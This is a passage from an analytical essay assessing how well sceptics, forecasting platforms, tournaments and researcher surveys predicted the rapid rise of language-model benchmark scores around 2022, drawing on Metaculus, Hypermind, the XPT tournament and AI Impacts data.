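He deserves more credit than anyone else in this group. His story is public, reliably dated and specific enough to be proved wrong, and it places the training of chatbots and the excitement over them in roughly the right years. But it is one story by one person, and it became famous partly because it turned out well. He told Collier that he had thought through the obvious next steps for existing technology and had "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He later recalled that, a month before ChatGPT's reception reassured him, he felt mildly bad about having built the story around chatbots.

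### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, criticized GPT-3 within three months of its announcement. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued that the model had no idea what it was talking about. They designed their test questions to be difficult, dropped those that a game running on GPT-3 had answered reasonably, and did not claim that the questions were a fair sample. Their examples show that the model could fail in strange ways, but not how often it did.

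Marcus restated the case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which the magazine Nautilus published on 10 March 2022, less than four weeks before PaLM. In one of his examples, GPT-3 had to continue a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and can't smell whether it is all right. GPT-3 wrote that the person drinks it and dies. Marcus argued that a system that makes such mistakes doesn't understand what it writes, and that the scaling laws were no reassurance because they concern predicting words, not understanding them. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In a late 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, a purely rule-based program had beaten the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

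The failure of an earlier forecast also gave Marcus and others good reason to doubt new predictions about deep learning. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than they were within five years. By March 2022, as Marcus pointed out, it had not replaced a single radiologist.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made a related criticism in a 2021 paper. Nautilus quotes its best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", which means that language models string words together according to how often they occur together in the training text, without reference to their meaning. The paper also warned that readers would see meaning in the fluent output, and that models trained on huge amounts of web text would absorb its prejudices. It didn't predict when progress would stop. A model that fits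 the description could still score very high on tests, because the phrase describes how a model produces its answers, not how good they are.

The surge therefore did not refute much of this scepticism. People who thought in 2021 that language models don't understand anything could still think so after GPT-4, and new examples of the models' unreliability soon appeared. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it warned that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible-sounding but wrong answers, a problem GPT-3's critics had pointed out in 2020.

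But Marcus also suggested that deep learning might already be running into scaling limits and was "perhaps" approaching a point of diminishing returns. He wrote that recent work on models larger than GPT-3 had found that scaling was starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Less than four months later, Minerva scored far higher than earlier models on the MATH benchmark, which tests contest mathematics, something most people would count as reasoning.

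In Marcus's defence, Minerva's gain did not come from size alone, so a strict reader could accept the result and still hold that scaling by itself was faltering on reasoning. His words were also hedged, although the title was not. Yet anyone who relied on the article to predict the following year would have expected a slowdown, and progress sped up instead. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. That was its larger theme, and the surge doesn't refute it, but his description leaves out the passage about limits that might already have arrived.

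The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* raises a different kind of doubt. It accepts the scaling laws and grants that loss will keep falling, but denies that larger models will be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, is not. It predicts that they will get better at producing text that looks like abstract reasoning, but that this will be of little use. This forecast is easier to test than most because it separates the loss from its usefulness. Loss did keep falling, but the prediction about usefulness fared badly during the surge, since Minerva made its gains on MATH, where an answer that merely looks like reasoning gets no credit. One could reply that GPT-2 already had the same kind of ability in a weaker form, but then the claim no longer limits what larger models can do.

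### Metaculus and the date of "weakly general AI"

Since before GPT-3, Metaculus, a website that collects, combines and scores volunteers' forecasts, has asked its users when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. According to Alexander, the system must interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass the SAT, an American college admission test. It must also explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges talk with it and fail to tell it from a person. Metaculus gives more weight to users with good records when it calculates the published date.

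The forecast date started at about 2055. It fell to 2033 after GPT-3, then rose by fifteen years, according to Alexander. Around April 2022 it fell steeply to a new low, and neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 changed it much. In July 2026 Metaculus listed it as 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters.

Commenters on the site mostly attributed the 2022 drop to PaLM. The model confirmed that a much larger training run still brought the gains that the scaling laws implied, though it contained no major new idea. One user concluded that Google could now turn money into better models almost automatically. In May, DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, released Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The public took little notice of PaLM or Gato.

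This could be seen as foresight. The forecasters reacted to a technical paper seven months before ChatGPT. On this reading, they were right not to change their forecast in December 2022, when the chatbot surprised others, because they were forecasting abilities rather than products and had already taken into account the ability it showed.

The size of the fall is also more defensible than it looks. Suppose a forecaster in early 2022 thinks scaling is equally likely to keep working, which would bring general AI around 2030, or to stall, which would delay it until around 2050. Her average date is 2040. If PaLM then convinces her that scaling works, she should move to 2030, even though PaLM did exactly what the published formula implied. One user made a similar point in the comments, that the results were predictable but still removed uncertainty.

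The rise between the two falls is much harder to explain. Evidence that scaling was failing would explain it, but Alexander finds approximately none. Perhaps the lack of news played a part. Some months after GPT-3, Branwen challenged his readers to name even one new model of the same type as large as an older Microsoft model with 17 billion parameters. Forecasters who had expected a rush of giant models may have moved back toward their old dates when none came. If so, they misjudged how long such projects take, since the scaling curve hadn't changed.

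Part of the movement may not reflect evidence at all. Kokotajlo, who by then worked at OpenAI, commented that he had returned to the question in April and May 2022 after not forecasting on it for about two years. He had rethought the question and built better models of it, and he suspected that prominent events often shift forecasts because they prompt people to revisit old ones. Another user, ranked among the site's top hundred, thought the crowd's forecast had been wildly out of line with progress before the drop and perhaps still was.

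On balance, the series is better evidence that Metaculus users noticed the surge early than that they predicted it. In early 2022, a few months before Minerva, their predicted date was still much later than it had been after GPT-3. The question also concerns a later and more demanding event than the surge, so the series can't be scored against the events of 2022 as Metaculus's forecasts of benchmark scores can.

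Alexander cites data by the forecaster Vasco Grilo on 1,373 settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a simple rule that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. The site's users evidently knew something about AI, but either they found it harder to predict than other subjects or the site asked harder questions about it.

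### Cotra's model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to replace such guesses with a calculation. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, had asked her when to expect transformative AI, which Alexander defines as AI that can do everything as well as humans. She started from the computing power of the human brain and estimated how much more it would take to train an AI system that used as much. No existing computer came close, and building one that could do it would have cost trillions of dollars. But computers were getting cheaper, economies were growing and investors were becoming more interested in AI, so she modeled when the falling price would meet what somebody was willing to pay. Her median estimate was 2052.

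Cotra argued that computing power would matter most. She discussed at length the obvious objection that a powerful computer is not enough, just as the Wright brothers needed to understand flight and could not simply copy a bird's wingspan. The surge supports her argument about computing power more than the date she predicted, because PaLM and the other models of 2022 owed a good deal to larger training runs.

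In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. By Alexander's rough count, one and a half of her four reasons were that the GPT models had impressed her more than she expected, one was that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and one and a half were corrections to other inputs, such as the price of computing in 2020, which she had set too high. She had spent more time than almost anyone on the effects of computing power and believed that scale would be decisive, yet she still found the language models of those two years better than she had expected. Her model was not meant to forecast chatbots or test scores, and it is too early to grade either 2052 or 2040.

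## Forecasting contests on AI test scores, 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had released the MATH benchmark, opened a contest to forecast AI test scores. Open Philanthropy funded the contest, and he ran it on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions.

### The 2021 contest on Hypermind

Entrants had until the end of September to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing in short videos. The fourth measures how often a system still recognises the object in a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 set after somebody has altered the picture to fool it. Two further questions asked how much computing power various countries and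 organisations would use.

Entrants gave a probability distribution for each date. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters earn the most on average if they report what they believe. The prizes totaled $30,000, or $5,000 per question, but only $3,000 of the total was for the 2022 forecasts.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast (points) | Inside the 90% interval? |
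|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

Two of the four results, both on tests of language models, were above the crowd's 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about one in twenty. The results weren't fully independent, but the two misses came from different models. Minerva set the record on MATH, and Chinchilla, which DeepMind had presented in March 2022, held the record on MMLU.

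The crowd's MMLU forecast for June 2022 was already too low about ten weeks after the contest closed. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, scored 60.0% in December 2021, according to the list of records in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022).

Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters. When he first saw the forecasts, he was surprised that the crowd predicted a score as high as 52% on MATH in 2025, since the record was 6.9% and he thought most people would get fewer than half of the problems right. He wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He also believes that the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted slower progress than he did, and recalls that at least one person called MATH pointless when it came out because it was so far beyond what models could do. This is only his impression, since his colleagues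 had not recorded numerical forecasts.

### One paper at the deadline

The best result published by 30 June 2022 decided the MATH question. The Minerva paper is dated 29 June, and Steinhardt counts the result as released on the day the forecasts resolved, which he was told was a coincidence. If the contest had ended a day or two earlier, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, the lowest possible outcome because a record can't fall. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high, and people might have concluded that forecasters were too excited about AI.

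However, published scores understated what models could do. The OpenAI model that scored 19.1% in the Minerva paper was already publicly available, but its score didn't count until that paper came out. The forecast of 12.7% was therefore about six points below what existing models could do, even without Minerva.

The crowd's forecasts for later years were also far too low, so the deadline wasn't the main problem. In 2021 the crowd predicted 21% on MATH for June 2023 and 31% for June 2024, but the record in June 2023 was already 69.6%. An earlier deadline would have saved only the 2022 forecast.

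Minerva's score rose so much because the researchers had combined several improvements, which Steinhardt reviewed less than three weeks later. The extra mathematical text came to only about 5% of PaLM's original training text, but it included formulas that earlier collections of web pages had filtered out. The researchers also used chain-of-thought prompting to get step-by-step solutions. Taking the most common answer from many attempts added almost 17 points, compared with only 7 points from increasing the model's size from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

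Voting helps because a problem has many possible wrong answers, so a model's mistakes are usually spread among them. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time. In 64 attempts, the right answer will appear about 19 times and each wrong answer no more than about 3 times, so the vote will almost always be right.

In 2021 the only published results on MATH apparently came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chain-of-thought prompting or voting. Extrapolating from them meant assuming that people would keep using the models in the same way. The history of other benchmarks gave some reason to doubt this. On LAMBADA, which asks a model for the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. In July 2022 Steinhardt's group looked at a range of benchmarks and found that very large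 early gains were common, usually followed by slower ones. A forecaster who knew this in 2021 could reasonably have kept a median of 12.7%, but should have given a score of 50% more than a tiny chance.

### Whether the forecasters were simply bad

Steinhardt considered whether the results reflected his entrants more than AI progress. The prizes were small. He counted 60 to 70 participants, so if the 2022 prizes were split equally among the six questions, the average entrant could expect about $8 for predicting MATH that year. He later wrote that the people Hypermind had found seemed not very good at AI questions, or weren't trying hard enough.

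Hypermind also limited the width of the distributions that forecasters could enter on some questions, and it didn't let them combine several curves into one. They had no good way to enter a belief such as that the MATH score would probably stay near 12% but that there was a one-in-ten chance of a new method bringing it above 40%. Some of the crowd's intervals were therefore probably narrower than its members' real opinions.

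Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest and published his forecasts, complained about these limits at the time. After seeing the results, he called his MATH forecast quite poor and did not think the limits excused it. He hadn't used the widest distribution available, and he thought there was about a 90% chance that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have chosen any distribution. The limits may have mattered more on MMLU, where he thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval.

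Lifland had also expected slower progress than the crowd on every question about the pace of AI. According to his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, he still finished the 2022 round 70th out of 146, slightly above the middle, despite two bad misses. He could only have done so if many other entrants had missed badly too. (The ranking lists about twice as many people as Steinhardt counted, perhaps because not everybody answered every question.)

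Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI. They predicted the record on MATH for 2026, using a tool that allowed any distribution. They saw only about a one-in-four chance that any model would beat 50.3% by then, and Minerva reached that score in 2022. Hypermind's poorly paid forecasters had been more optimistic, expecting 52% by 2025. Samotsvety's worse result suggests that low pay or a clumsy website doesn't explain why Hypermind's forecasters did badly.

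Metaculus forecasters, a third group, also underestimated benchmark scores, though by much less. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and most forecasts on the resolved questions date from 2020 and 2021. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions with clear answers by June 2023, working out where each result fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If a crowd has no bias, a quarter of the results should fall in each quarter of its distributions.

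The results of all 69 questions were spread about evenly across the crowd's forecast distributions. But about half of the 32 benchmark results fell in the top quarter, so AI had improved faster on those tests than the crowd expected. The crowd overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It expected about 21,000 papers on language processing between February 2021 and February 2023, but about 17,000 appeared. It also expected the largest training run by early 2023 to use about 80% more computing power than it did.

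Most of the benchmark misses were small. On a test of finding objects in pictures, the crowd predicted 57.4 and the result was 58.7. Prieto suspects that on some questions forecasters stayed too close to the current record when months went by without a new one. On the language tests, models improved faster than expected at predicting text, but the records for answering questions about a passage and for turning questions into database commands did not change between mid-2021 and early 2023, although the crowd had expected them to rise. None of these tests resembled contest mathematics or professional exams. The results show that forecasters tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks well before Minerva, but not that they had any particular view of what language models were about to do.

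### Forecasts made after Minerva

On 17 July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU records for June 2023, with his reasoning. He had prepared them in a one-hour meeting with his research group.

For MATH, he started with the trend. The record had risen by 43 points since March 2021, or about 2.9 points a month, and at that rate it would reach 85% in another year. Since progress on other benchmarks usually slowed after a big jump, he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. He then listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as a better method than simple voting, and estimated what each would add. This also gave about 71%, provided that a large company tried. He saw a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. The median forecast on Metaculus was 74%, so he raised his own to 73%.

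On MMLU he noticed that the two best models were good at different things. Science and mathematics make up 19 of the 57 subjects. Minerva scored 75.0% on those, compared with 54.9% for Chinchilla, which held the record for the whole test. A model that matched the better of the two in every subject area would score

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

without any new idea at all. If progress from there continued at three quarters of its earlier pace, the score would be 85%. He settled on a median of 82%, since it was possible that no major new model would come out in time.

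| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | about 82% |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did well on both tests. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, which is about as close as one can expect from a year away. Hypermind's forecast for MATH was also acceptable, but the MMLU result was far outside its distribution. Steinhardt pointed out in July, when Hypermind's entrants still had until 14 August to change their forecasts, that its MMLU median was below the 74.2% achievable by combining two existing models. Commenters on his later post wondered whether some forecasts were left over from 2021, and whether Hypermind had held guesses down by displaying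 the current record next to the question.

Steinhardt also checked whether the gains had come from the sources he expected. He had predicted that gains on MMLU would come from general improvements in language models, and GPT-4 set the record without any special training for the test. Researchers set the record on MATH with a version of GPT-4 that they had trained further on mathematics. Steinhardt roughly estimated that about half of the MATH gain came from a larger and better-trained model, and most of the rest from training it on step-by-step solutions. He had considered most of these improvements in advance but forgot that newer models would also learn from more text.

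The MATH record also depended on whether a model was allowed to run programs. Soon after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could write and run them. One of the people who had collected the human scores on MATH argued that this shouldn't count, because the original contests ban calculators and a program can solve many of the problems by trying every possible answer. The difference between the two scores is nearly as large as the gain over the previous year.

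These forecasts are the best numerical evidence that anybody anticipated part of the surge. The Metaculus crowd predicted a score of about 82% on MMLU four months before the release of ChatGPT and eight months before the release of GPT-4. But the crowd already knew about PaLM and Minerva, so it foresaw only the last part of the rise in ability.

Later forecasts suggest this wasn't just luck. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results and finds that most were fairly close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, where forecasters expected 62% and the best system reached 82%.

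### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

While Steinhardt was preparing his forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute was running a larger tournament that covered some of the same benchmarks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological weapons and other subjects. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade each other, so they rewarded good arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

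The tournament had four stages and ended on 31 October, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants made their initial forecasts on the benchmark questions around July and their final ones around October. In between, they explained their reasoning and read what others had written. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views.

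New results were more persuasive. In their first forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. By October, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably, and one participant cited the failure of Steinhardt's first contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The experts' first forecasts were higher, possibly because the experts had already heard about Minerva.

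In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which scored the questions that had been settled by then. The table comes from that paper and shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
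| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts. The first three rows presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved, since the chance of any exact score is close to zero. The MATH and MMLU questions were about 2024, more than a year after GPT-4. AI systems first performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. The table therefore shows how well the two groups foresaw the years after the surge, using what they knew just before ChatGPT.

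Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The experts gave the QuALITY result almost even odds and the MMLU result a one-in-four chance, so neither should have greatly surprised them. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold about a one-in-forty chance, and their highest probability, for the QuALITY result, was only one in five.

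The experts' advantage disappeared when the Forecasting Research Institute scored all 38 settled questions, out of 172 in the tournament. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Yet the typical participant did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Both rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

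The climate questions suggest that the AI experts may have done well because experts generally expect rapid progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI. Climate experts and superforecasters both expected green technology to improve much faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Their forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was about twice the superforecasters' forecast, and the real amount was a small fraction of either. The AI experts may well have known something that the superforecasters didn't, but four related questions aren't enough to tell whether they did better because of knowledge or enthusiasm.

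### Which group forecast best

After the results of June 2023, Steinhardt ranked the groups that had predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. He put the Metaculus crowd first, slightly ahead of himself, followed by the AI experts in the XPT, the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind. This reversed his opinion of a year earlier that experts were even slower than forecasters. He explains in *AI forecasting two years in* that he had based the earlier opinion on hallway conversations, while the experts in the XPT had written down numbers and had a small financial incentive to get them right. He adds that experts who agree to make formal forecasts may also be better at it than those who don't.

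The ranking rests on very little evidence, because there were only two results for 2023 and GPT-4 or a version of it produced both. If OpenAI had released the model four months later, neither result would have counted. Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2% on MMLU in October 2022, much closer to Hypermind's forecast than to the others. Another model might have raised the record by June, but the order of the groups depended a good deal on when OpenAI released GPT-4.

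The XPT hadn't asked about 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its participants on their 2024 forecasts before anyone knew that year's scores. He used the latest Metaculus forecast in place of the actual scores. It gave a 50% chance that the MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For a well-calibrated group, that chance should be about 5%. The method was reasonable at the time, but it meant grading the superforecasters and experts by how far they disagreed with Metaculus, which he had ranked first. The institute's scoring of 2025 uses actual results instead, and it also puts the experts ahead of the superforecasters on AI.

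The groups did not have the same information. Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts date from 17 July 2022, Hypermind closed on 14 August, and participants in the XPT typically submitted their final forecasts in October. The groups that did worse forecast later, which should have helped them, so the dates don't explain their worse results. A few people knew much more than everyone else. For example, one participant in both Hypermind and the XPT stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The top two forecasts are also not independent, because Steinhardt looked at the Metaculus median before settling on his own forecast for MATH.

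Most importantly, the ranking covers only forecasts made after Minerva. Before Minerva, Steinhardt, Lifland and Samotsvety had all expected slower progress on MATH than Hypermind's crowd, which was the least wrong of the four in 2021 but came last in 2023.

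## What AI researchers predicted in the summer of 2022

Two surveys from the spring and summer of 2022 come closer to showing what the typical AI researcher expected just before ChatGPT than forecasting contests do, because people choose to enter the contests. In one, AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey. In the other, researchers who work on language gave their views on scaling and guessed what their colleagues thought of it.

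### The 2016 survey, repeated

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS (the new name of NIPS) or ICML in 2021. It accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and received 738 responses, some incomplete, for a response rate of 17%. Grace (2022) called the set of questions "as similar to the 2016 one as practical", but only 45 of the respondents had also answered in 2016, according to Alexander.

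These researchers had more evidence to work from than the 2016 panel. PaLM and DALL-E 2 were announced two months before the survey opened, and the Minerva paper appeared during the survey's third week. The last responses came in 17 weeks before ChatGPT was released.

Yet the most general forecast had hardly moved. The researchers now gave HLMI an even chance by 2059, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts describes the timeline as about eight years shorter, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) later recalculated the 2022 date as 2060 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which leaves a change of one year. They also show that the year by which the panel saw a 10% chance of HLMI moved later, from 2025 to 2029, as did the even-chance date for automating all occupations,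 from 2138 to 2164.

Researchers had become much more optimistic about a few hard tasks in mathematics and writing. In Alexander's comparison, the forecast for proving publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, moved from 2051 to 2027, and writing a bestselling novel or story moved from 2046 to 2032. The panel had noticed some of the progress since 2016, but its forecasts for the tasks that language models were about to master didn't reflect it.

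### The milestones that ChatGPT met

Alexander graded this survey too, and in 2023 he counted nine milestones as already met. The table gives his dates. The 2016 forecasts he lists come only from the respondents who named years, so some differ from the published medians.

| Milestone | Year met (Alexander) | Forecast made in 2016 | Forecast made in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
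| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020.5 | 2025 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026.5 |
| Answer easily googled open-ended questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Give good answers to questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
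| Explain a machine's moves in a computer game to a layman | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

For eight of the nine tasks, researchers in 2022 predicted a later date than researchers in 2016 had. The predicted dates moved back by about four years on average, even though AI had already done these tasks or would do them within months.

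According to Alexander, the judges ruled that ChatGPT met five new milestones, which appear to be the five that his table dates to 2022. The researchers' median predictions for these milestones were five, four, five, ten and nine years. Alexander puts the right answer at about three months. But AI Impacts, as in 2016, counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year. By that definition the right answer was zero, because whatever ChatGPT did in November was already feasible in June.

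Alexander also reports that eight of the nine milestones fell outside the panel's 90% interval. As in 2016, this is really an 80% interval, so if the panel were well calibrated, about one event in ten should come that early.

The count of eight somewhat overstates the panel's error. Five of the nine milestones depend on a single product, so they are closer to one mistake than to five. The form also asked for a number of years, so a respondent who thought in whole years and put the 10% point one year away would have missed anything that happened before the end of 2022. But rounding can't explain medians of nine or ten years for milestones that were met in four months.

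Some of the grades are also doubtful. The sorting milestone required a system to learn the task without being given the form of the solution, but ChatGPT had learned from text that contains many sorting programs. The game milestone covered any game that a machine plays well, and a chatbot has no access to how another program chose its move. Without these two, ChatGPT still met the three question-answering milestones, for which the waits were four, five and ten years. A stricter grader might credit those to GPT-4 instead, which would change the errors by less than four months. Alexander's tables are also inconsistent. He counted speech transcription and making a 3D model from a video as met in his table for the 2016 survey, but not in his table for the 2022 survey. Respondents in 2022 expected both in 2027, so including them would add two more milestones that came early.

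The panel was also poor at predicting which tasks AI would master first. Alexander put the correlation between the expected and the actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. With only 32 tasks, a correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to just under 0.5, so the researchers may have known a little more than the estimate suggests, or nothing at all. As in 2016, they expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it hadn't done so when Alexander wrote.

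### Future dates for things already done

The strangest answers concern the first three rows of the table. Respondents expected machines to beat top poker players in five years, although machines had done so three years before the survey. They expected simple Python code and the image task in three years, although Alexander dates both to 2021. AI Impacts had kept milestones that had already been reached to match the 2016 questions, and a few respondents answered zero years.

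Perhaps they didn't know. AI research has many subfields, and AI Impacts assigned the milestones at random, so someone who works on medical images might have had to predict when AI would win at poker. *Scientific American* had reported the poker victory under a headline saying that AI had conquered the game's final milestone, but few researchers need to follow poker. Most of them write code, and they predicted a shorter wait for the Python milestone than for the poker one, as one would expect if ignorance was part of the problem.

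Others may have read the descriptions strictly. This would explain the Python forecasts quite well, because the full description set such strict conditions that someone who knew all about AI coding tools in 2022 could honestly have said that none met them. It explains the poker forecasts badly, because AI Impacts described that milestone in one short sentence about playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. If strict reading were the main cause, the milestone with the most conditions should have had the longest predicted wait, but the opposite happened.

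Respondents may also have assumed that nobody would ask about a task that was already done. The form had no box for "this exists", so a respondent who remembered the poker program had to enter zero years, and might have wondered whether the question was about a harder task. The half of respondents who gave probabilities instead of years could only indicate that a task was done by answering 100%.

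Some of the survey's wording encouraged this assumption. AI Impacts had left explanatory notes from 2016 in the survey, so respondents in 2022 read that deep networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples to learn a category, with references to papers from 2015. The sorting milestone had a similar note about what early systems could not do. Anyone who thought these notes were current would have concluded that AI could not yet do the tasks. But the milestones on poker, Python and grouping images had no such notes, so the notes can't explain the oddest answers.

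Alexander answers the objection that these were trick questions by pointing to the five ChatGPT milestones. No system was known to have met them when the survey closed, so respondents had no reason to suspect a trick, but they predicted waits at least as long as for the disputed questions. The argument is good but not conclusive, because the same list included very ambitious tasks, such as proving new theorems worthy of top journals. A respondent who assumed that everything on the list was years away would have misjudged these five milestones too.

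He suspects that many respondents named a wait that sounded reasonable and would have named the same one in any year. If they had all done so, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median shift was half that, three years. Poker fits his suspicion, because the predicted wait grew from three years to five after a machine had won. Python doesn't, because its predicted wait fell from ten years to three. Respondents probably guessed quickly in any case, since AI Impacts expected the median respondent to finish the whole survey in about 15 minutes.

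It seems likely that all of these contributed, and that ignorance and quick guessing mattered more than strict reading. The three old milestones are therefore weak evidence about foresight and should not count as failed forecasts, because someone who hasn't heard of an event can still be good at predicting others. Without them, at least five of the other six milestones still arrived before the panel's 10% year, so the conclusion that researchers expected progress on language much too late still holds. But the answers don't represent what specialists in each task knew, because the respondents were a cross-section of the field, answering quickly about tasks that were mostly not their own.

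### What language researchers thought of scaling

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) specialize in building systems that handle human language. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed them about the field's main controversies for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). The survey targeted people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met this criterion, about 5% of all those eligible.

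Each respondent agreed or disagreed, strongly or weakly, with a series of statements, and then guessed what share of other researchers would agree. These guesses make the survey a "metasurvey".

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
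| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Some language model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

On the first statement, respondents thought nearly half of their colleagues believed in scaling, but only about one in six did. This was the largest gap in the survey.

Part of the gap may come from the way people guess. Respondents chose among five ranges, such as 40–60%, and the average guesses in the table all lie between 47% and 65%. When everybody guesses near the middle, the errors are largest for the most one-sided opinions. But this can't be the whole explanation. Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as word senses or the grammar of a sentence, and about as many thought that they would require strong assumptions built in by experts.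 Although these opinions were already near the middle, respondents underestimated how common they were by at least 12 percentage points, so they did think their field was more devoted to scaling than it was.

This is a reason to be cautious about anyone's recollection of what "the field" expected. In June 2022, NLP researchers thought that almost three times as many of their colleagues believed in scaling as actually did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the latest large models did not represent the views of the research community as a whole.

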